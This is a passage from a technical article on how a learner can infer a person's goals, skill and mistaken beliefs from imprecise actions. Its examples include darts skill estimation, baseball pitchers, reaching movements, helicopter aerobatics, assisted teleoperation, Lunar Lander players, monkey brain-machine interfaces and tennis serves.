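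$$V(t,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2)}\big[R(t+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The person picks a target by the softmax rule, with V(t,σ) in place of Q(s,a), which gives each target a probability P(t|σ,β).

The dart then lands at x, which is the target plus a random error drawn from a bell curve of width σ. Bayes' rule runs the model backwards, from the landing point to the target. The softmax denominator is the same for every target, so it cancels, and what remains is

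$$P(t\mid x,\sigma,\beta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,V(t,\sigma)\big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The first factor favours targets worth aiming at for someone this imprecise, and the second favours targets close to where the dart landed.

Suppose the two zones from the throwing game lie on a line with their centres 50 cm apart, and σ is 10 cm for the imprecise thrower. A dart lands between the centres, 23 cm from the narrow zone's and 27 cm from the broad zone's. If those centres are the only possible targets, a dart is 2.7 times as likely to land there when aimed at the narrow zone as when aimed at the broad one. But the broad zone is worth 3.9 points more to this thrower, which makes them 7 times as likely to aim at it. Together, these ratios give a 72% probability that the thrower was aiming at the broad zone, even though the dart landed closer to the centre of the narrow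 one.

The learner doesn't usually know σ or β either. For any guess at the two, it can compute the probability of a landing point by adding up all the targets that could have led to it:

$$P(x\mid\sigma,\beta)=\sum_{t}P(t\mid\sigma,\beta)\,P(x\mid t,\sigma)$$

JEEDS keeps a grid of possible pairs of σ and β and uses this probability to update its belief in each pair after every throw.

JEEDS takes the reward as known, so it estimates a person's skill and not their goal. That suits darts, where everyone wants points. When the goal is unknown, the same formula can be used to estimate the reward weights along with σ and β, but the answer may be less certain. Suppose the imprecise thrower aims at the broad zone ten times, and a learner is given σ and β and compares two possible goals. The thrower either wants to score points or wants to hit the broad zone for its own sake, and with the second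 goal would always aim there. The ten throws favour the second goal by about 4 to 1. A learner that ignored imprecision would put the odds at about 10⁸⁷ to 1.

So modelling the noise keeps the right goal among the candidates but doesn't establish that it is the right one. Changing the point values would help identify it. If the broad zone were worth only 5 points, this thrower would average 4.8 points by aiming there and still 14.4 by aiming at the narrow zone, so someone who wanted points would switch to the narrow one.

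### A shaky hand or a poor choice

If the learner knew every target, it could estimate σ from the standard deviation of the misses. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera use this as a baseline in their simulations and test several ways of estimating σ without knowing the targets.

One method uses only the person's average score and estimates how imprecise someone who always chose the best target would have to be to score the same. This works for people who do choose perfectly, but for anyone else it attributes points lost through bad choices to imprecision. Another method assumes that the person aims at one of a few obvious targets, apart from an occasional random throw. Its estimates also got worse when the simulated players chose badly.

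JEEDS did much better. In a one-dimensional version of darts, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera simulated players whose choices were in the worst quarter of a scale on which zero means choosing at random. JEEDS was the only method whose error in estimating σ fell almost to zero within 1,000 throws. With players who chose perfectly, a method that assumed good choices learned faster, because JEEDS first had to infer that the player chose well.

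One of the methods that failed on demonstrators who chose poorly was a version of JEEDS that kept separate probability distributions over σ and β. After a wild throw, the learner should raise the probability of imprecise execution with good judgment and of precise execution with bad judgment, and lower the probability of precise execution with good judgment. Separate distributions can't represent the first two as alternative explanations for the throw.

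The method assumes that people's errors average out to zero, since a thrower who always pulls to the left looks like someone aiming further left. It also assumes that the errors are the same size wherever the person aims, and that people know how imprecise they are. If an overconfident thrower keeps aiming at the narrow zone, JEEDS will mistake them for a poor chooser, even though they are choosing well for the accuracy they think they have.

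### Lopsided and changing errors

JEEDS describes imprecision with one number, but a dart player may miss more vertically than horizontally. In *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024) work out where such players should aim. The learner's task is harder because it must estimate the horizontal spread, the vertical spread, and the correlation between them. JEEDS's grid of 33 values for each of σ and β has 1,089 combinations. Replacing σ with these three numbers would raise that to nearly 1.2 million at the same resolution.

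Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, replace the grid with a particle filter. Their method, Monte Carlo Skill Estimation (MCSE), starts with 1,000 random guesses, called particles, each of which gives a value for every noise parameter and for β. After each throw, it does the following:

1. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that throw under the particle's values, adding up all the possible targets as JEEDS does.
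2. If too few particles still have much weight, it draws a new set. It picks 90% from the old particles in proportion to their weights, so good guesses get copied, and makes the other 10% new random guesses.
3. It shifts every particle slightly at random, which stops the copies from being identical and lets the estimates follow a person whose skill changes.

The estimate at any point is the weighted average of the particles.

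Nieves-Rivera and Archibald tested MCSE on simulated players who each threw 100 darts at boards with shuffled scores. Some players always chose the best target for their own noise, and others chose imperfectly in one of three ways, with at least 4,000 players of each type. They scored each estimate by the Jeffreys divergence between the estimated and true error distributions, which is zero when the two match. After 100 throws, the average divergence was between 1 and 2 for MCSE, while for JEEDS it was about 9 for players who always chose the best target and 12 to 15 for the rest.

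Almost all of the improvement came from players with lopsided errors. Both methods scored below 2 on the 14% of players whose errors were roughly symmetric. How much MCSE helps with real people therefore depends on how lopsided their errors are. The simulation drew its spreads at random from a range of 3 to 150 mm, which probably makes lopsided errors more common than they are among real throwers.

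In another test, the players' skill changed while they threw, for example from a spread of around 10 mm to one of around 140 mm. When the change was sudden, MCSE recovered quickly, but JEEDS never fully recovered. When the change was gradual, MCSE's error stayed below that of JEEDS, but it rose above 5 and was still rising at the end. Few people's aim worsens that much in an afternoon, so ordinary fatigue may be easier to track.

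The researchers also applied both methods to Major League Baseball pitchers, using public data on where each pitch went in 2021. They chose three pitchers who allowed very few walks per inning, which usually indicates accuracy, and three who allowed many, all of whom had thrown at least 100 fastballs. The table gives the estimated spread of each pitcher's fastballs (the determinant of the covariance matrix, where lower means more accurate) and the estimated chance that a fastball aimed at the middle of the strike zone lands within the zone.

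| Pitcher | Walks per inning | Spread, JEEDS | Spread, MCSE | In the zone, JEEDS | In the zone, MCSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chris Martin | 0.091 | 0.162 | 0.019 | 63% | 95% |
| Jacob deGrom | 0.124 | 0.278 | 0.011 | 54% | 98% |
| Corey Kluber | 0.128 | 0.585 | 0.030 | 42% | 90% |
| Tucker Davidson | 0.673 | 0.424 | 0.017 | 47% | 95% |
| Jake Diekman | 0.736 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 46% | 63% |
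| Tanner Scott | 0.741 | 0.597 | 0.024 | 41% | 90% |

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald note that under both methods, the pitchers with few walks have a smaller spread on average. For MCSE, this difference is almost entirely due to Diekman. Without him, the other two pitchers with many walks average 0.0205, compared with 0.020 for the three with few walks.

The two methods also give very different results for the same pitches. DeGrom's estimated rate of hitting the strike zone is 54% under one and 98% under the other, so at least one must be wrong. The researchers say they can't tell which method is closer, because nobody knows the pitchers' true errors. Walks are an imperfect check, since a pitcher may deliberately aim at the edge of the zone.

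The disagreement matters for inferring goals. If JEEDS is right, a pitch at the edge of the zone could easily have missed its target, but if MCSE is right, the pitcher is much more likely to have aimed there.

### When noise grows with effort

A throw is a single action, but someone reaching for a cup makes many small corrections on the way. Human movement also becomes more variable the harder the muscles work, which the darts model leaves out. Someone who wants to be accurate therefore has a reason to move gently, and a learner can wrongly infer that they are trying to save effort.

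A one-step example shows why. A person wants to move their hand a distance g, and sends a motor command u that moves it u on average, with a random error of size cu. They dislike missing, and they may also dislike effort, which costs them r times u². (Control theory usually describes goals as costs to minimise, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The expected cost is

$$(u-g)^2+c^2u^2+ru^2$$

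and the command that minimises it is

$$u=\frac{g}{1+c^2+r}$$

The noise c² and the effort penalty r have the same effect on the command. If the target is 10 cm away, c is 0.5 (noisier than a real arm) and r is 0, the best command is 8 cm. A learner that assumes the noise is the same for every command will infer that r is 0.25. If it doesn't know where the target is, it may conclude that the person wanted to stop at 8 cm.

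The learner can resolve this using the scatter. The hand lands at 8 cm on average with a standard deviation of 4 cm, so c must be 0.5. That value accounts for the whole shortfall, so the effort cost is zero. The learner used scatter in the darts example to infer how difficult each target was for that person, and here uses it to infer how much caution to expect.

In *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022) prove a general version for movements with many steps. In a standard model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a person's average movement depends only on their costs if the noise has a fixed size. If the noise grows with the command, the average movement also depends on the noise, so a learner that gets the noise wrong can't get the costs right by averaging more movements.

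Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, developed a method for inferring the costs under this kind of noise. Inverse optimal control is the control theorists' name for roughly the same task as IRL. In simplified form, their model of a movement is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\xi_t+\varepsilon_t\,C\,u_t$$

Here x_t is the state of the arm, such as its position and speed, and u_t is the motor command. The matrices A and B describe how the arm moves, ξ_t is noise of fixed size, and the last term is noise that grows with the command. The person can't sense the state exactly, so they act on an estimate of it. The learner sees the movement but not the commands or the person's estimate.

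To test a guess at the costs, the learner works out how someone with those costs would best control their arm and estimate its state. It then goes through the recorded movement one step at a time, keeping a probability distribution over what the person believes about their arm. From this, it predicts where the arm will go next and scores the guess by how probable the actual movement was. The actual movement is also evidence about what the person believed, so the learner updates the distribution before the next step. It repeats the procedure with other guesses and keeps the costs that make the recorded movements most probable.

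The researchers tested this on simulated reaching movements with three unknown costs: effort, speed at the end of the movement, and acceleration at the end. The average error in the estimates was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. When they removed the command-dependent noise from the learner's model, the error rose to 1.766. Using fixed noise of the right average size instead gave an error of 0.702, but nobody would know the right average for a real person without already knowing their costs.

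In all these tests, the learner was given a model of the noise and had to infer only the costs. Schultheis and colleagues justify this by noting that movement scientists often have accurate models of the noise and know least about the costs. They also fitted the method to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets, and movements simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the real ones. This match is encouraging but doesn't confirm the inferred costs, because the monkey's true costs are unknown and the one-step example shows that different costs can produce the same average movement.

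### Poor sight or a liking for light

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) remove two of these restrictions in a follow-up, *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*. They allow for non-linear dynamics, such as those of a two-joint arm, and estimate the noise together with the costs. To do this, they treat the system as linear near each recorded movement.

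Their tests used four simulated tasks, each with two unknown costs and two unknown noise levels, one for movement and one for perception. The baseline was an IRL method that attributes the person's variability to their choice of action and does not model what they can perceive. The researchers measured error relative to the true value, so 0.11 means an estimate was off by 11%.

| Simulated task | Median error, with perception modelled | Median error, baseline |
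| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

Part of the gap comes from asking the baseline for noise levels, which methods of its kind don't normally estimate.

A more telling experiment put a simulated traveller in a room with a light at one side. The further the traveller is from the light, the less accurately they can sense their position. They want to finish at a target away from the light, so they first walk towards the light to find out where they are, then turn back towards the target. An observer could easily think the traveller enjoys being near the light.

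Straub and colleagues included both explanations in the model, as a level of perceptual noise and a penalty for being away from the light. They then simulated 100 walks by a traveller with poor perception and no interest in the light. Both the new method and the baseline identified the target. The new method also estimated the noise roughly correctly and inferred almost no preference for light, but the baseline attributed the detour to a preference for the lit side of the room.

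A robot that made the baseline's mistake might try to help by leaving the traveller by the lamp. With the correct explanation, it could tell them where they are or guide them straight to the target.

The simulated traveller behaved exactly as the learner's model assumed, and the learner was told which two explanations to consider. Straub and colleagues warn that as the number of unknowns grows, several explanations may fit equally well. Their approximations also work better for a person who has one rough idea of where they are than for someone who thinks they could be in either of two quite different places.

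### One intended flight from several imperfect ones

For some tasks, the learner can recover the path that the person was trying to follow without inferring a cost function. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) did this with aerobatics by a remote-controlled helicopter. Even an expert pilot can't fly a perfect loop, but the pilot's loops go wrong in different ways, so together they contain information about the loop the pilot intended.

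Simply averaging the flights doesn't work. The pilot flies some parts faster on one attempt than on another, so at a given second the helicopter may be upside down in one flight and still climbing in another. The average could also be a path that no helicopter can fly.

Coates and colleagues treat the intended flight as a hidden sequence of states and controls, z, and each recorded flight k as a distorted copy of it:

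$$y^k_j=z_{\tau^k_j}+\delta^k_j+\omega_j$$

The record y at moment j of flight k corresponds to moment τ of the intended flight, so the flights can differ in speed. The term δ is a slow drift in position, which pilots find hard to avoid during aerobatics, and ω is ordinary noise. The intended flight also has to fit an approximate model of helicopter physics. The learner corrects this model where all the flights depart from it in the same way.

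The algorithm starts with a guess at how the flights line up in time. It uses that alignment to estimate the intended flight and the sizes of the various errors, then uses the estimated flight to find a better alignment. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. The researchers also added some of the advice a novice pilot would get, such as keeping a flip in one place and a loop in one vertical plane.

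The algorithm recovered intended loops that were rounder and more consistent than any the pilot had flown, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. The helicopter then flew the recovered paths itself, and Coates and colleagues report that it outperformed the pilot on every manoeuvre. For rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the best earlier autopilot, which followed a path that engineers had specified by hand. The recovered path also worked on the first attempt for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. Hand-designed paths for this manoeuvre had failed repeatedly.

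The helicopter also flew a complete airshow, with an average position error of 3.29 metres on its first try. After the researchers used data from its own flights to improve the physics model, the error fell to 1.75 metres.

The algorithm infers the pilot's intended path but not the full goal, which would include why the pilot wanted a loop and what to do if a tree were in the way. It also relies on the pilot's errors differing between flights, so the advice about staying in one place matters because it can correct an error that appears in every flight.

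### Helping an operator whose control is imprecise

Recent work on remote-controlled robots applies the same ideas while the person is still at the controls. In *Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an operator makes a rough movement with handheld controllers, and the robot infers what they meant, then does the task by itself.

Adaptor learns to ignore operators' imprecision by training on artificial errors. The researchers take an expert's movement, add random noise to it, and train a neural network to produce the expert's actions from the noisy version. They also reduce each movement to a few key points, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the original path. The network combines these points with camera images and a written instruction. In training, it often receives only the beginning of a movement, so that operators can later stop partway and leave the rest to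 the robot.

Eleven people tried Adaptor on six tasks, including folding a shirt and taking the cap off a pen, after practising for 30, 60 or 120 minutes. With direct control, the least practised group succeeded 38% of the time and the most practised group 83%. With Adaptor, the rates were 83% and 95%. Adaptor therefore helped most where control was worst, as we would expect if it corrects imprecision. But each group had only three or four people, so individual differences could account for some of this pattern.

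In simulation, Adaptor did worst with almost no artificial noise, because the network learned one expert's style. Too much noise also hurt performance by obscuring what the operator was trying to do. Liu and colleagues picked a moderate level for everyone, whereas JEEDS would estimate a level for each person.

The artificial errors are independent from one moment to the next, so they resemble a shaky hand more than a wrong idea of how the robot moves. The researchers say the system still makes mistakes when operators behave very differently from the demonstrator, as untrained novices do. Users rated it above the alternatives on nine of ten questions. The exception was how safe it felt, because they couldn't intervene once the robot had started.

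In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) correct the operator's commands before the robot carries them out. They chose three tasks that skilled operators almost always fail: moving a plate of eight small tomatoes, handing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. An operator moving the plate holds one controller for each robot arm, and a small difference in height between their hands is enough to tip the tomatoes off.

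Their system, GLIDE, uses an AI coding agent to write rules, called guardrails, that adjust commands likely to cause a failure. For the plate, the guardrails limit the difference in height between the two arms. After every ten attempts, the agent studies the recordings and revises its code. In one round with the marker, the robot got it upright in nine of ten attempts but then knocked it over as the gripper let go, so the agent added a slow, controlled release.

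| Success in ten attempts | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guardrails written by a human expert | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Best guardrails written by GLIDE | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The researchers then trained robots on the corrected demonstrations, including failed ones. The robots succeeded on seven, six and six attempts out of ten with the guardrails still active, and on zero, four and four without them. With so few attempts, a difference of one or two means little, but the improvement over unaided operators is too large to be due to chance.

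The researchers describe the task to GLIDE in words, so it doesn't have to infer the goal. This is also its main weakness as a way of learning what someone wants. A guardrail can't distinguish a slip from a deliberate action that its author didn't foresee, and the first guardrails for the marker slowed movements the operators had intended. If a learner is given only the corrected commands, it will mistake the coding agent's idea of the task for the operator's. GLIDE records both the operator's command and the one the robot carried out, so a learner could use the original commands to estimate how imprecise the operator was.

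## Mistaken beliefs: measuring them on tasks with known goals

If a cart moves twice as far as it is pushed, a driver who thinks it moves only as far as they push it will land at 6 when they want 3. A learner can't tell from the pushes which of the two positions the driver wanted. The learner can avoid this ambiguity by setting the goal itself. If it asks the driver to stop at 4 and they push 4, the cart lands at 8, and the learner knows the driver didn't want that.

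Suppose the learner considers two beliefs the driver might hold, that the cart moves by the size of the push or by twice that. With the same reward, pushes and choice precision as before, a push of 4 has a probability of 0.56 under the first belief and about one in nine million under the second. This single push favours the first belief, which the driver actually holds, by about 5 million to 1. When the driver later makes a push of 3 with an unknown goal, the learner can use that belief to conclude that the driver wanted 3.

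Reddy and colleagues extend this two-stage approach to tasks with many steps. Their method learns a person's internal dynamics model on tasks with known rewards, then uses that model to interpret the person's actions on tasks with unknown rewards. It assumes that the learner has access to the real dynamics, that the person's beliefs have stopped changing, and that the person acts almost optimally given those beliefs.

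### Fitting a belief to someone's actions

The learner needs to know what outcomes the person expected from each action. Those outcomes may never have happened, so the only evidence of them is the person's choice of actions. The usual way to learn dynamics, recording which state follows each action, would recover the real dynamics instead.

The learner therefore looks for beliefs that would make the actions sensible. Each training task i has its own known reward R_i and its own action values Q_i, but all the tasks share one internal dynamics model, $\hat{T}$. The action values have to make the observed actions probable under the softmax rule. They also have to follow from the beliefs, through the soft Bellman equation. The Bellman error measures how far they are from doing so:

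$$\delta_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\sum_{s'}\hat{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

Ideally, the learner would maximise the probability of the actions while keeping δ at zero for every task, state and action. Without that constraint, Q could take whatever values fit the actions best, and the learner could infer nothing about $\hat{T}$ from the actions.

Meeting the constraint exactly is impractical in large or continuous environments, so Reddy and colleagues replace it with a penalty. The learner adjusts Q and $\hat{T}$ together to minimise

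$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first sum covers the observed actions and the second covers all states and actions, or a random sample of them if the states are continuous. The constant ρ sets how heavily inconsistency is penalized. If it is too low, the action values can become inconsistent with the beliefs they are supposed to follow from. In one of the published reviews of Reddy and colleagues' paper, the reviewer calls the penalty method inefficient and unstable, though still sound.

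A single training task isn't enough if the learner allows any kind of belief. If the driver only ever aims for 4, the learner could explain every push by supposing that the driver expected it to end at 4, and would learn nothing about what the driver expects when aiming elsewhere. More tasks rule this out, because a driver who pushes 4 to reach 4 and 2 to reach 2 can't believe that every push leads to 4.

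The learner can also start from the assumption that the person's beliefs resemble reality. In what Reddy and colleagues call the action-intent prior, the person expects each action to do what some other action really does:

$$\hat{T}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}T(s'\mid s,a')\,f(a'\mid s,a)$$

Here f gives the probability that the person, in state s, expects action a to have the real effect of action a′. For example, the cart driver expects a push of 3 to do what a push of 1.5 does. The paper calls a′ the intended action, although the driver intends a push of 3. The prior excludes beliefs in outcomes that no available action could produce, which leaves less to learn, but it would fail for someone who thinks a button moves them two squares when every button moves them one.

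### Using the belief to help, or to find the goal

Once the learner has an estimate of the person's beliefs, it can correct their actions as they make them. It works out which next state the person expects and carries out the action most likely to produce it:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{T}(\cdot\mid s,a_h)\,\|\,T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

The person's own action is a_h, and D_KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. When the driver pushes 3, expecting to land at 3, the machine substitutes a push of 1.5. This doesn't require inferring why the driver wants to be there. The estimated beliefs can also replace the real dynamics in an ordinary IRL method, which then infers a reward.

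Reddy and colleagues first tested both uses on simulated users, whose beliefs they could check. On a grid of 49 squares, one user had mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, so they might believe that "left" always moved them down. Another had mixed them up differently in different squares. Estimates of the users' beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks, and the first user's beliefs were much easier to estimate. The action-intent prior helped with the first user but had mixed effects with the second.

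Another simulated user steered a point towards a target with arrow keys. The keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user believed that they set its speed and that it had no inertia, so the point overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. The method recovered both mistaken beliefs from 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks, far more than most people would agree to give.

To test reward inference, the researchers returned to the grid and the user who consistently mixed up the buttons. They trained a policy on each inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward it collected. Standard IRL, which assumes that the user understands the buttons, failed to learn a useful reward, but the same method recovered accurate rewards when it was given the estimated beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than random but much worse than estimating the beliefs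 first.

A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper thought it unfair to compare the method only with standard IRL and asked for a comparison with joint learning. The published paper includes one, which largely resolves the objection, though the method's advantage probably comes as much from the extra information in the known-goal tasks as from the algorithm. The reviewer also asked what happens when someone's beliefs are only slightly wrong. The simulated users' beliefs were badly wrong, so standard IRL had little chance of doing well.

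### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known goals. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people.

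Seven numbers control the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. The learner looked for settings under which the players' unassisted actions would have been closer to optimal. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, and the best-fitting game was slower than the real one. This makes some sense, because players often crashed into the ground and seemed to underestimate gravity, and forces are weaker in a slower game.

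Some people played with assistance before playing without it, so the researchers based each person's assistance on the unassisted rounds of earlier participants. A model fitted afterwards to the person's own rounds matched the one used to assist them. The players evidently shared the error, whatever it was, so a model of earlier players' mistakes could help later ones.

Assistance significantly increased successful landings and reduced crashes. The test statistics were F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p below 0.0001 for both, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The players' own ratings also changed:

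| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | Unassisted | Assisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |

Without assistance, players mostly felt that the game registered their actions but didn't do what they meant, as you would expect if their beliefs about the controls were mistaken. Of the changes in the first two rows, only the first was statistically significant.

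### False belief or slow reactions?

Someone who understands gravity but takes half a second to react will also brake too late. Their actions would suit a slower game, so the learner would wrongly infer that they believe the game is slower, because it could explain late braking only by varying the physics it assumed they believed in.

Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them, and so plan with a simpler model. A reviewer of their paper raised a similar question about the grid experiment, asking whether a user who knew how the buttons worked would make mistakes because they had to choose under time pressure. The grid users were simulated and simply had false beliefs, but the question applies well to the human players.

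Better play under assistance doesn't settle this, because assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help a player with either false beliefs or slow reactions. Players also went from 18 actions a minute to 84 with assistance, so finger speed hadn't been limiting them, but the speed of their decisions may have been.

Pausing the game before each decision would be more informative, because players with slow reactions should then brake on time, while those who underestimate gravity should still brake late. Asking players to predict where a falling lander will be a second later could help identify simplified planning, since someone who knows the physics but doesn't plan with it should predict correctly.

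When the learner is helping someone in the same game, it may not matter much whether the person's errors come from a false belief or from slow reactions. The cause matters more when the learner uses its estimate from the game to infer the person's goals in other tasks. A false belief about gravity would also affect a flight plan the person writes at a desk, but slow reactions wouldn't, so a learner that corrected the plan for slow reactions would introduce an error.

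A reviewer suggested asking people to hover the lander, to test whether the learned beliefs helped infer this new goal. The human study tested only assistance, so the evidence that the method can recover a reward from misguided demonstrations comes from simulated users.

Game designers can write down a reward, but in the same reviews, Reddy and colleagues' first reviewer asked how anyone would get a person to optimise a specified reward in a real application. The Lunar Lander reward penalises speed and tilt as well as crashes. A player who doesn't mind a fast descent, as long as it ends between the flags, may look like one who thinks the game runs slower than it does. Inferring a player's beliefs therefore requires knowing the goal they adopted, which could differ from the one in the instructions.

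### Commands from a monkey's brain

Brain-machine interfaces allow a stricter test, because the experimenter designs the link between command and movement. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied two rhesus monkeys that moved a cursor to targets on a screen using the activity of tens of neurons in the motor cortex. The cursor followed a rule that the researchers had set:

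$$x_t=A\,x_{t-1}+B\,u_t+b$$

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, and u is the recorded neural activity. The learner estimated a second set of values for A, B and b, which describe how the monkey expected the cursor to respond.

It did this by assuming that the monkey always aimed straight at the target from where it thought the cursor was. Signals from the eyes took 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 133 in the other, so each monkey had to predict the cursor's current position. The data supported this, because the monkeys' commands pointed closest to the target when drawn from the cursor's current position rather than from where they had last seen it.

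Both monkeys had success rates near 100% and average movement times below one second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path. When Golub and colleagues interpreted the commands through the estimated beliefs, the commands pointed much more directly at the target, even on many of the roundabout trials. The difference between the estimated beliefs and the real rule explained about 65% of the cursor's error (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). The researchers calculated these figures on trials left out of the fitting.

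To check whether the method had mistaken noise for a pattern, the researchers simulated monkeys with correct beliefs and realistically noisy neurons. In these simulations the estimated beliefs made the errors larger, whereas they had made them smaller in the real data. This is better evidence of a mistaken internal model than the Lunar Lander study provides, although several versions of the model, with different assumptions about how the monkeys tracked the cursor, fitted about equally well.

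The method failed when Golub and colleagues gave it the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity. Many patterns of neural activity can produce the same cursor movement, and a monkey may be right about the effects of some patterns and wrong about others. Its misses can therefore point in different directions even if its beliefs never change. A learner given only the cursor's movement would probably attribute these errors to imprecise movement, so it helps to record a person's raw commands as well as their results.

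*Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, a 2013 paper by the same three researchers, introduced the approach. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the monkey's hidden predictions and updating its estimate of the beliefs behind them. Reddy and colleagues point out that this version requires linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. Those assumptions suit cursor control better than most everyday tasks.

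### Students with misconceptions

A teacher usually knows what a student is trying to do, so a classroom exercise is a task with a known goal. *Inferring Learners' Knowledge from Their Actions* (Anna Rafferty, Michelle LaMar and Thomas Griffiths, 2015) relies on this. According to Reddy and colleagues, Rafferty's work infers students' incorrect beliefs in settings such as educational games, then uses them to give personalised hints and feedback. The method chooses from a fixed list of possible beliefs instead of fitting continuous quantities such as the strength of gravity.

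For example, a student asked to solve 2(x + 3) = 10 might write 2x + 3 = 10. This could be a slip or a misconception about brackets. If students who understand brackets make this error on 5% of problems, and students with the misconception make it every time, three such answers in a row favour the misconception by 8,000 to 1.

A short list makes the result easy for a teacher to act on, but the student's actual misconception may not be on it.

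### What tennis players believe about their serves

Professional tennis players have practised far more than most operators or students, and their goal seems obvious. A server aims to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses this setting to estimate how likely servers believe each serve is to land in, and how likely they believe they are to win the rally if it does.

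For each guess at these beliefs, the learner works backwards from the end of a service game to find the server's chance of winning from every score. It then uses the softmax rule to predict serve directions. Rawat and Rust explain that this works because the reward is known (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and the researchers restrict the form of the beliefs.

The main analysis covers ten pairings of leading players on hard courts. Anderson and colleagues estimated the real chances from the outcomes of the serves and compared them with the beliefs that best explained the players' choices. They also tried different assumptions about how far ahead the server plans. The table gives results for four pairings.

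| Server and opponent | Service games won | Chance of winning implied by beliefs, if planning for the point | Chance implied by beliefs, if planning for the game | Chance with the best serve directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% | 88% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% | 94% |

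If Nadal was planning to win the whole game, his serves to Federer imply that he was much too pessimistic about his chances. If he was planning only to win each point, they imply a realistic view of his overall chances, though he could still be wrong about which serves work best. The known goal is less certain than it looks, because planning for the game fitted the serves best in only one of the ten pairings. Planning for the point fitted best in four, and thinking only about the current serve fitted best in three. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves fitted better than all three accounts.

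Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main weakness is mistaken beliefs, rather than an inability to choose well given those beliefs. The estimated randomness in their choices was very small. But the same probabilities have to fit both the choices and the outcomes of the serves, so the estimated beliefs are a compromise between the two, and the players' real beliefs could be further from the truth.

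Servers may also vary their serves to stay unpredictable, even when they have no false beliefs. Under a model with almost no random choice, a server mixes directions only if they think the directions are about equally good. A server who knows that one direction is better but mixes them anyway would look much the same. The researchers accept that receivers would eventually adapt to a server who always chose the best direction, which would reduce the gains in the last column. They also calculated mixed strategies that are harder to detect, and these still increased the chance of winning.

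Servers may also know things that the data leave out, such as how tired they are. Anderson and colleagues reply that their alternative strategies win more often on average even without that information. This supports the claim that players could do better, but it gives weaker support to any particular estimate of what players believe.

In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues asked eight college tennis players to choose the best targets for their serves and marked each target on the court with tape. The players then hit 567 serves at these targets. The researchers estimated where each player's serves centred, separately for first and second serves and for four target areas, which gave 64 cases.

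In 57 cases, the stated target was closer to the edge of the service box than the centre of the actual serves was. The players had said they would use the same targets for first and second serves, but the gap was larger on second serves, where a miss loses the point. The centres were still slightly too close to the edge in 44 cases, but they were much nearer to the best place to aim, given each player's accuracy, than the stated targets were.

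The players seem to allow for their own errors better than they can describe. Sandholtz and colleagues can't say whether the players aimed somewhere safer than the tape or aimed at the tape and consistently missed. Some players also heard others choose their targets, which may have encouraged bold answers. Even so, a learner that assumed the players aimed at their stated targets would misjudge either their real targets or how their serves miss.

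### Correcting a teacher without explaining the error

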